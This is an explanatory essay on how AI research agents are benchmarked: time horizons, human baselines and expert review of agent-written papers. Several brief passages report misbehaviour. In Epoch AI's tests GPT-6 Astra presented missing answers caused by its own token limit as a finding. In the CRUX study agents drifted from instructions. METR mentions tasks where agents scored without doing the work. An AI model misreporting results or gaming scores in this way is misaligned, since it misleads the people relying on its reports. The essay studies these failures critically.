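To isolate that effect, an evaluator has to change only the instructions for a project. For *ASI-Bench*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote four prompts for each of 60 projects in 11 scientific fields, and kept each project's data, required output and grading the same.

In one project, the agent receives measurements of a pattern that changes over time and has to predict its later state. The project has four versions of the prompt. The most detailed gives the equation behind the pattern and a step-by-step method for solving it. The second describes the type of equation and lists some suitable methods. The third contains only the aim and the data. The fourth adds distractions, such as descriptions of unrelated equations, wrong suggestions and chatter about sport.

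| What the prompt contains | Average of 18 agents | GPT-5.6 Sol at highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Full method and procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method named, no procedure | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Aim and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Aim and data, with distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Agents scored about 22 points lower on average when the procedure was removed from the prompt, and only 2.5 points lower still when the name of the method was removed too. Zhou and colleagues infer that agents have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing one. That would agree with the ResearchGym experiment, where a description of the winning idea was not enough. But in the pattern project, the fullest prompt also contains the equation, which the agent otherwise has to discover, so part of the 22-point drop may come from withholding some of the answer, not just the instructions for reaching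 it.

The best agent did about as well without the method's name as with it, since the two-point difference is within the variation between its runs. An incomplete instruction can even increase token use. Agents used 59% more tokens when given only the method's name than when given the full procedure, and also more than when given no method.

*PersonaScienceBench* (2026) instead gives the agent someone to consult on the same projects. A model plays a researcher who approves the agent's plan and can advise on the method. *PersonaScienceBench* warns that a score obtained this way doesn't measure autonomous performance, even though the written task is the same.

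### Cost and tools

An agent may also score higher because it had better tools or spent more money. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2026), in *AstaBench*, argue that most comparisons of research agents don't account for this. AstaBench therefore provides standard tools for searching the scientific literature, so that an agent doesn't win merely by having a better search engine, and its leaderboard shows each entry's cost.

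In the April 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 58.0% at an average of $3.54 per problem. GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61, so someone with thousands of routine problems might well choose it instead. Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.6, by 2.7 points but cost about 62% more per problem.

Given only the aim and the data on ASI-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.9 at a cost of $684 for the whole set, while Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7 for $2,728. Running GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort raised its score to 51.6 and the cost to $1,550. These runs had no external tools. AutoResearchExam also cuts off the internet, whereas ResearchGym allows a filtered search. An agent that can't look anything up has to rely on the methods it learned in training.

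The harness also affected scores on ASI-Bench, where MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16.2 in its maker's harness and 23.3 in Claude Code. But a more elaborate harness isn't always better. Zou and colleagues tested six research strategies with the same model and code editor. A simple strategy that kept a change only if it improved the score averaged 0.192, nearly the same as the best complex strategy, which averaged 0.193.

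### Why the scores differ so much

The 21.5 on ResearchClawBench and the 58.0% on AstaBench measure different things. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0% on AstaBench and 20.7 on ResearchClawBench, partly because the scales differ. A report as good as the published paper gets 50 on ResearchClawBench, so 20.7 is about 41% of the paper's score.

Task size also affects the score. Many AstaBench problems test a single skill, such as finding papers or analysing a dataset, and the overall score averages these with complete projects. On the hardest complete projects, the best agent in the original 2025 results often completed 60% to 70% of the steps, but it finished only 3% of the projects without a fault. Errors add up over a project, since ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, would all succeed only about 3% of the time.

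The amount of help a model gets explains much of the remaining difference in scores. GPT-5.5, which took several of these tests, scored 57.6 on ASI-Bench with the full procedure and 29.3 with only the aim and the data. It scored 43.1% on BixBench3, which also provides the methods. ResearchClawBench provides no method and requires a written argument as well as a correct result.

Even there, an expert has already chosen a question that the data can answer. The researcher with the leaf classifier could not be sure of that. Her photographs might have been too few or too poor for any method to do better than 81 in 100, and in that case the right result of the night's work would have been a report of that limit.

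## How is a model's work compared with a human researcher's?

A few skilled people could have helped the researcher find out whether 81 in 100 was the limit. If five specialists had each spent a day on the same photographs and none had got past 82, she would have had good reason to believe an agent that reported no progress. Evaluators use the term "human baseline" for the result people achieve, or the time they take, on the same task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because people do better with more time and work much faster on code they already know.

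### Equal hours for people and agents

METR's 2024 benchmark RE-Bench was an early attempt to compare AI agents directly with human experts. It has seven difficult machine-learning engineering tasks, each designed to take eight hours. When both had the same amount of time, agents did better than the experts on short time budgets but worse on longer ones.

Starace and colleagues saw the same reversal on PaperBench. They gave people almost the same instructions for reproducing papers as they gave the agents. The expert score was the best of three attempts at each paper, a higher standard than the average attempt. People recorded their hours on timesheets, including any when an experiment ran unattended overnight. OpenAI's o1 was given 36 hours. It was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The human scores rose slowly at the start, perhaps because people were still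 reading the paper, and passed o1's after 24 hours.

The agent would therefore have ranked above the experts if the evaluation had ended after three hours, but below them if it had ended after 30. It wrote a lot of code quickly and then failed to work out what to do next, and extra time is of little use to an agent that can't tell which part of its work is weak.

Newer agents make better use of the time. On AutoResearchExam they kept improving for the full 24 hours, although that benchmark has no human competitors. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

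### Turning human times into a time horizon

A contest over a fixed number of hours covers one set of tasks, which soon become too easy for models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a measure that could put models from 2019 and 2025 on one scale. It rates a task's difficulty by how long the task takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

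The study began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and the other seven were the RE-Bench tasks. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats and then writing a program to do it takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics card takes eight hours.

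The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task (the square root of 2 × 8) rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

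Each agent made about eight attempts at every task, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, they set a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 100%, to each agent's results:

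p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that best match the record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty. Kwa and colleagues don't name the base of the logarithm. If it is 2, β is the slope per doubling of task length.

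Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.8 per doubling. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or 83%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives 17%.

| Human time | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 83% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 17% |

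The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Predicted success is 80% where β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln(0.8 / 0.2), which is 1.39. Dividing by β, which is 0.8, gives 1.73, so the 80% horizon is four hours halved 1.73 times, or about 1.2 hours.

Real agents' success fell off more gradually than in the example. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. In the example, the 80% horizon was 3.3 times shorter. Someone who wants to use results without checking them would need a success rate much higher than 80%, and the horizon shrinks fast as the required rate rises. At 99%, the agent in the example would have a horizon of four and a half minutes. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives no 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks,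 and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Difficulty and running time

People now commonly cite METR's chart of these horizons against the models' release dates in arguments about AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting it repeatedly, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the human workforce.

A four-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though many people take it to mean that the agent can work alone for four hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because agents often write a program in one go. An agent can also run for a very long time on something easy. The leaf agent worked all night, but if a specialist could have made the same improvement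 in three hours, the job was a three-hour task.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. By this rule, trying forty settings from a list overnight would be forty short tasks, but forty experiments that each depend on the previous result would be one long task.

The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that such an agent has failed may therefore never produce a success.

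### The record since 2025

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In a revised version of their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months between the two models.

GPT-4 repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 sampled failures, while o1, a later model, did so in only two of 32. But o1 gave up or stopped too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4. The two samples aren't quite comparable, since o1 failed on harder tasks. Still, half of o1's failures came from a bad decision about when to stop, which is a matter of self-assessment.

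In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could earn points without doing the work. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table's estimates use the revised tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

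| Model | First estimate published | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |

The new estimate was 55% higher than the old one for GPT-5 and 57% lower for one version of GPT-4. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and chance variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to a change in the software that runs the tests. The new estimates shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

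By then the best models were nearing the limit of what the tasks could measure. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too low, but she wrote that she didn't take the estimate literally. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the data hardly distinguish a horizon of 12 hours from one of 40. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

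A month later, METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks, and could not. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tried could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably, though METR based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

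METR needed harder tasks and added them in its update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. For tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours for public models. METR also added tasks that call for judgement.

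A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3 times in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. Kwa and colleagues extended the seven-month trend to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. A model that started at 27 hours and doubled its horizon every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours around September 2027. This date is a simple extrapolation that assumes the pace holds and the longer tasks measure the same ability.

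Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is compatible with a 27-hour horizon, which is about three and a half working days, because a model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. With the slope of 0.8 from the earlier example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 39% of 40-hour tasks.

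### People who don't know the code

METR's figures for how long tasks take humans come mostly from contractors who were new to the project. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on some repairs to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

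METR accepts the point and tells readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. A task that takes a contractor four hours might take a maintainer only 13 to 48 minutes. The researcher with the leaf classifier wrote the program herself, so a job she expects to take her four hours could be far beyond an agent with a four-hour horizon.

This affects how long the horizons are more than how fast they grow. If contractors are always about ten times slower, every horizon is about ten times too long for an insider, and the doubling time stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the ratio changed with task length, which could easily happen because a newcomer to a month-long project has time to learn the code.

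### Tidier tasks than real work

A program has to be able to score every task, so the tasks have clear instructions and a definite end. Real work involves other people, changing circumstances and unwritten aims. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 such features, which they called "messiness", and found that among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. However, performance improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks. METR relies on that finding to defend the trend, but even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so they were still less messy than most jobs.

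METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than economically valuable work. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. It therefore warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

Critics think the gap is bigger than such warnings suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on jobs their own staff gave to agents. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

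The comparison is indirect because Naam estimated these models' horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of using horizons measured by METR. The companies' records may also include jobs that no one could have finished, an objection Naam himself addresses. And if the companies estimated how long each job would take their own experienced staff, the difference between contractors and insiders could account for much of the 33-fold gap. That explanation still supports Naam's practical advice that a company should not rely on METR's chart to judge what its agents can do for its own staff.

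### Few long tasks, and guessed times

The most capable models fail only on long tasks, and there are few of those. With the January tasks, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

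Measuring human performance on long tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. It would take even longer if half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in the original study.

METR argues that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. A set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon, but an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this claim by repeating the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

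The horizons themselves changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were counted. The original method leaves those attempts out, so a task that three people abandoned and one quick person finished in two hours counts as a two-hour task. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

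If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this possible bias. The January revision, which shortened the doubling time by a fifth, is another reason for caution about the trend.

### Software as a stand-in for research

Using human time as a measure of difficulty assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. This is mostly true over the full range from one second to 30 hours, and in the original study human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in success. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation, and found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly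 more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Every model in the table above has a horizon longer than 30 minutes, so the correction affects the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

Outside software, the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) says METR's measure makes very different tasks comparable, but notes that AI struggles with some simple spatial and physical puzzles and quickly does other things that would take a person an extremely long time. METR agrees that time horizons differ between fields, and expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. In July 2025 it applied the method to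 nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving cars, and found broadly similar growth in time horizons from very different starting points.

All nine were benchmarks, though, and most benchmarks have checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models in these fields by automatically rewarding right answers, so progress there may be faster than on work that is hard to check.

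Research includes a lot of that work, and METR's tasks included little of it before November. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the January set had 157 tasks from HCAST, 66 that take less than a minute, and five from RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks are the closest to research, but even they give the agent a problem and a score to improve. A long horizon on these tasks is good evidence that an agent can carry out a large, well-defined engineering project, such as rebuilding the leaf classifier's training program. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would notice that the photographs were too poor for any program to do better.

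## What do experts find when they judge open-ended research by models?

Suppose the leaf agent works all night and reports that no program could do better than 81 in 100 with these photographs. That could be a very useful result for the researcher, or it could only mean that the agent chose forty bad experiments. Testing on the hidden photographs can't show which is true, because the agent hasn't changed the classifier. An expert has to read the record and judge whether the agent tried the right things.

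### Where automatic scoring stops working

A program can grade research only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as success. If the question is open, two agents may answer different questions, and their answers can't be compared on a common scale. If the method is open, a program may mark a sound analysis as wrong, which is why BixBench3 prescribes its methods. If the standard is open too, the grader has to decide whether a result is new and important and whether the evidence is strong enough.

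Even ordinary software has some of this problem. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use as it stood, because of missing tests, formatting faults or poor quality. A grader that only ran the code would have passed it. Models have improved a great deal since then. In June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but still did much worse on challenges that called for strategic judgement.

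### How far reviewers agree

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to academic conferences for peer review. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, submitted three to a 2025 workshop whose reviewers didn't know who had written any of the papers. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper from a system called Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

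Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such acceptances are weak evidence, partly because reviewers disagree so much. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a second run of the process would have turned down about half of the papers that the first run accepted. For example, if each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250, each accepts 125 papers that the other rejects, which is half of the papers it accepts.

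Machine-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If each paper from a weak system has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Careful reading by experts avoids both problems, but people who know the exact subject must spend days on each paper, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two research questions.

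### The shadow evaluation

The researchers call their method a shadow evaluation. They find a high-quality paper that is not yet public, give an agent its central question, and ask its authors to review what the agent writes as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer on the web or remember it from training. The reviewers have spent months on the same question, so a plausible but empty result is unlikely to fool them.

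The study is part of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* introduced the project as a way to study a few long, messy, real-world tasks closely instead of scoring many tasks automatically.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The one that Kirgis and colleagues call Personas was about the characters a language model can take on and how far people can control them. The other, TabPFN, was about detecting when the data given to a table-reading model stop resembling the data it was designed to handle. For the leaf classifier, such a method would raise an alarm when people start sending it photographs of bare winter twigs.

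Claude Opus 4.8 attempted both questions in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from several companies. Each agent had its own computer, rented graphics cards, access to the open web and $3,000 to spend on running the model. It could delegate work to subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising directions and helped set budgets they thought sufficient.

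People intervened three times. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline from five days to six, and told the agents to rewrite papers that nobody could follow.

### Two rejections

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. Both reviews were unambiguous.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
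|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left but never changed direction. It concluded that the detector it was looking for could not exist, which is much the same claim the leaf agent made in the opening example, and wrote that up as a negative result. Viet Nguyen called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal was possible.

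The Personas agent started with the claim that traits trained into a model would carry over to behaviour outside the training. It gave this up after an early test and focused on showing that the negative result held for models of several sizes. A comparison with a rival method then overturned the paper's new main claim as well. With the extra day, the agent ran a nine-hour test of one more method, which failed. David Africa described its choices of method as "bizarre" and noted that its hypotheses got narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

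The agents were good at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, fetched reviews by email, and got four rented machines working after repeated crashes. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about how the agents would fail expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved every error except the OpenClaw fault.

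Both reviewers praised the literature searches and recognised the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own early ideas. They also found a few minor results interesting. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training on the misaligned style alone didn't have this effect.

### Where the projects went wrong

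Kirgis and colleagues read the full logs and identified five recurring failures: poor judgement about what a publishable paper needs, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions.

Both agents showed poor judgement early. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small dataset, often synthetic or hand-picked, and dropped it when the result was weak. If a test is so small that it detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that relies on it will discard a correct idea 70% of the time. Both agents worked down from their best idea and settled on their weakest. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five.

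The referee subagent gave the agents good warning that their papers were failing. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it made many of the objections that the experts later raised. For example, it pointed out that a null result on six hand-designed statistics did not rule out a useful signal, which was also Viet Nguyen's main complaint. But it mixed the fatal objections with dozens of small ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They narrowed their claims and added caveats until the remaining claims were accurate but covered very little.

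They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* tested how well this tool separates good papers from bad ones. The tool's scores averaged 5.59 for papers that human reviewers had accepted and 5.34 for rejected papers, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points in the human reviewers' own scores. Reviewers' scores help to decide which papers a conference accepts, so the comparison favours the human reviewers, but a gap of 0.25 still gives an agent little reason to trust a favourable verdict from the tool.

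The referee subagent looks better, though its record is hard to interpret. It mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, so it was too generous. Both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the subagent can tell good papers from bad ones would require some good papers too.

Neither agent ever abandoned its project and started over. Both could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. This may be partly because the test required a paper and didn't allow the agents to report that they had nothing worth publishing, though a human researcher might still have changed course while there was time.

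Both runs used less than half of the $3,000. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing what a person can do in seven hours, and don't account for the fact that they could reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in that period.

Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit in the instructions, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for this. Each agent had a paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one used it. The Personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 15.

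The study's collaborators disagree about the underlying cause. Some think the models lack creativity, others think they can't let go of an early belief, and the logs are consistent with either explanation.

### A second model and harness

A poor harness can make a good model look incapable, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. When the agent stopped with budget left, the harness had another copy of the model review the paper and then restarted the agent with that review.

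The second agent also ran experiments too small to support its claims and made no new contribution. It improved on the first by finding a real dataset with a shift in it, whereas the OpenClaw agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, and only a few hundred dollars were left when it began to write.

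Reasoning effort visibly affected the quality of the papers. In two earlier trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and returned unreadable papers within a few days. The researchers didn't think them worth sending to the reviewers.

### How much weight two papers can bear

Five runs on two questions are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are convincing evidence of how a project can fail, because the same mistakes appear in both subjects and with models from two companies.

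A more serious difficulty is that the reviewers knew a machine had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and are among the study's co-authors. All of this could have lowered the scores, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the AI referee had no such stake and made similar criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that other experts can disagree with them, but they held back the detailed logs for the TabPFN project, whose paper was still unpublished when the study appeared.

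The more important gap is that nobody gave the same questions to capable people who were new to them and had six days. The original researchers had months and used far more computing time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the reviewers criticized the choice of experiments, not the number. That is a good answer to the objection that the agents had too few resources, but we still don't know whether a new doctoral student would have scored above 2 out of 6 after a week.

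The models tested are also no longer the best. The study couldn't include Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, and newer models have come out since.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested some of those newer models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. In October 2026, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

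Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because someone would have to find and fix each fault before using the work. Models can also have a high average score but rarely get a whole task right, as on AstaBench's complete projects. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

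One of the failures would have been hard for a program to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The code had run and the percentage was correct, so a reader had to ask why so many answers were missing. The leaf agent would need to ask the same kind of question about a suspiciously high score.

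*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on 11 tasks, which six models each attempted once. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas when choosing what to try, didn't revise their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the important findings. Because the models prefer their own work, asking them to compare it with a person's wouldn't have exposed the problem.

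Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results but 17 points apart on the hand-marked tasks. Either these tasks measure something the benchmarks miss, or 11 tasks with one attempt each are too few for a reliable comparison. If luck typically moved the difference between two models by 25 points on a single task, it would move the average difference over 11 tasks by about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to be pure chance, though the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

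Epoch AI does now partly automate one job, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues removed that task from the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Designing a test and grading an argument

The judgement tasks that METR added in November come closer to the work of a senior researcher. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The summary doesn't cover whether any design came close, and METR may have a high bar because it builds evaluations for a living. But the task is a good one, because the researchers who score the designs are the people who would use them.

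In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This tests judgment separately from the ability to produce ideas, and research needs both. An agent that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will have trouble choosing between its own hypotheses.

Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a lead author on the CRUX study, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks.

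### The proofs of 2026

The rejected papers seem hard to reconcile with what AI did in mathematics in the same year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had already helped solve long-open problems. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science about how long it must take to solve a certain logic problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

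These results rule out the simplest interpretation of the CRUX study, that models can't have original ideas. But a famous open problem requires less judgement from a model, because mathematicians have already stated it exactly, agreed that it matters, and established what would count as solving it. In contrast, the TabPFN agent had to decide for itself what evidence would be enough.

A reliable checker also lets a system succeed when most of its attempts fail. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each of 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and the checker rejects the failures. Now suppose the same system writes 500 research papers, 1% of them good, and the only judge accepts every good paper but also 5% of the bad ones. The judge accepts about five good papers and 25 bad ones, so only one accepted paper in six is good. More attempts would produce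 more good papers, but someone would still have to separate them from the bad ones the judge accepted.

Developers can use the same checker in training by rewarding each right answer. That is probably one reason progress has been faster in programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes a small sign of this difference in Anthropic's benchmark results. Fable 5.2 generally beats the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 still leads on two tests in which a judge assesses finished work.

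The line between the two kinds of research is moving. Mowshowitz also reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, used it to produce original academic research that was interesting and useful. Mollick's example is evidence that a model can do good open-ended work, but it is one person's account of a task he chose and doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed.

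Negative results remain especially hard to establish for agents working without a checker. A system that claims no fast algorithm exists for a problem has to supply a proof, and Lean will reject the proof if a step is missing. The TabPFN agent claimed that no detector was possible, but it could offer only six failed attempts, which are very weak evidence that a seventh would fail.

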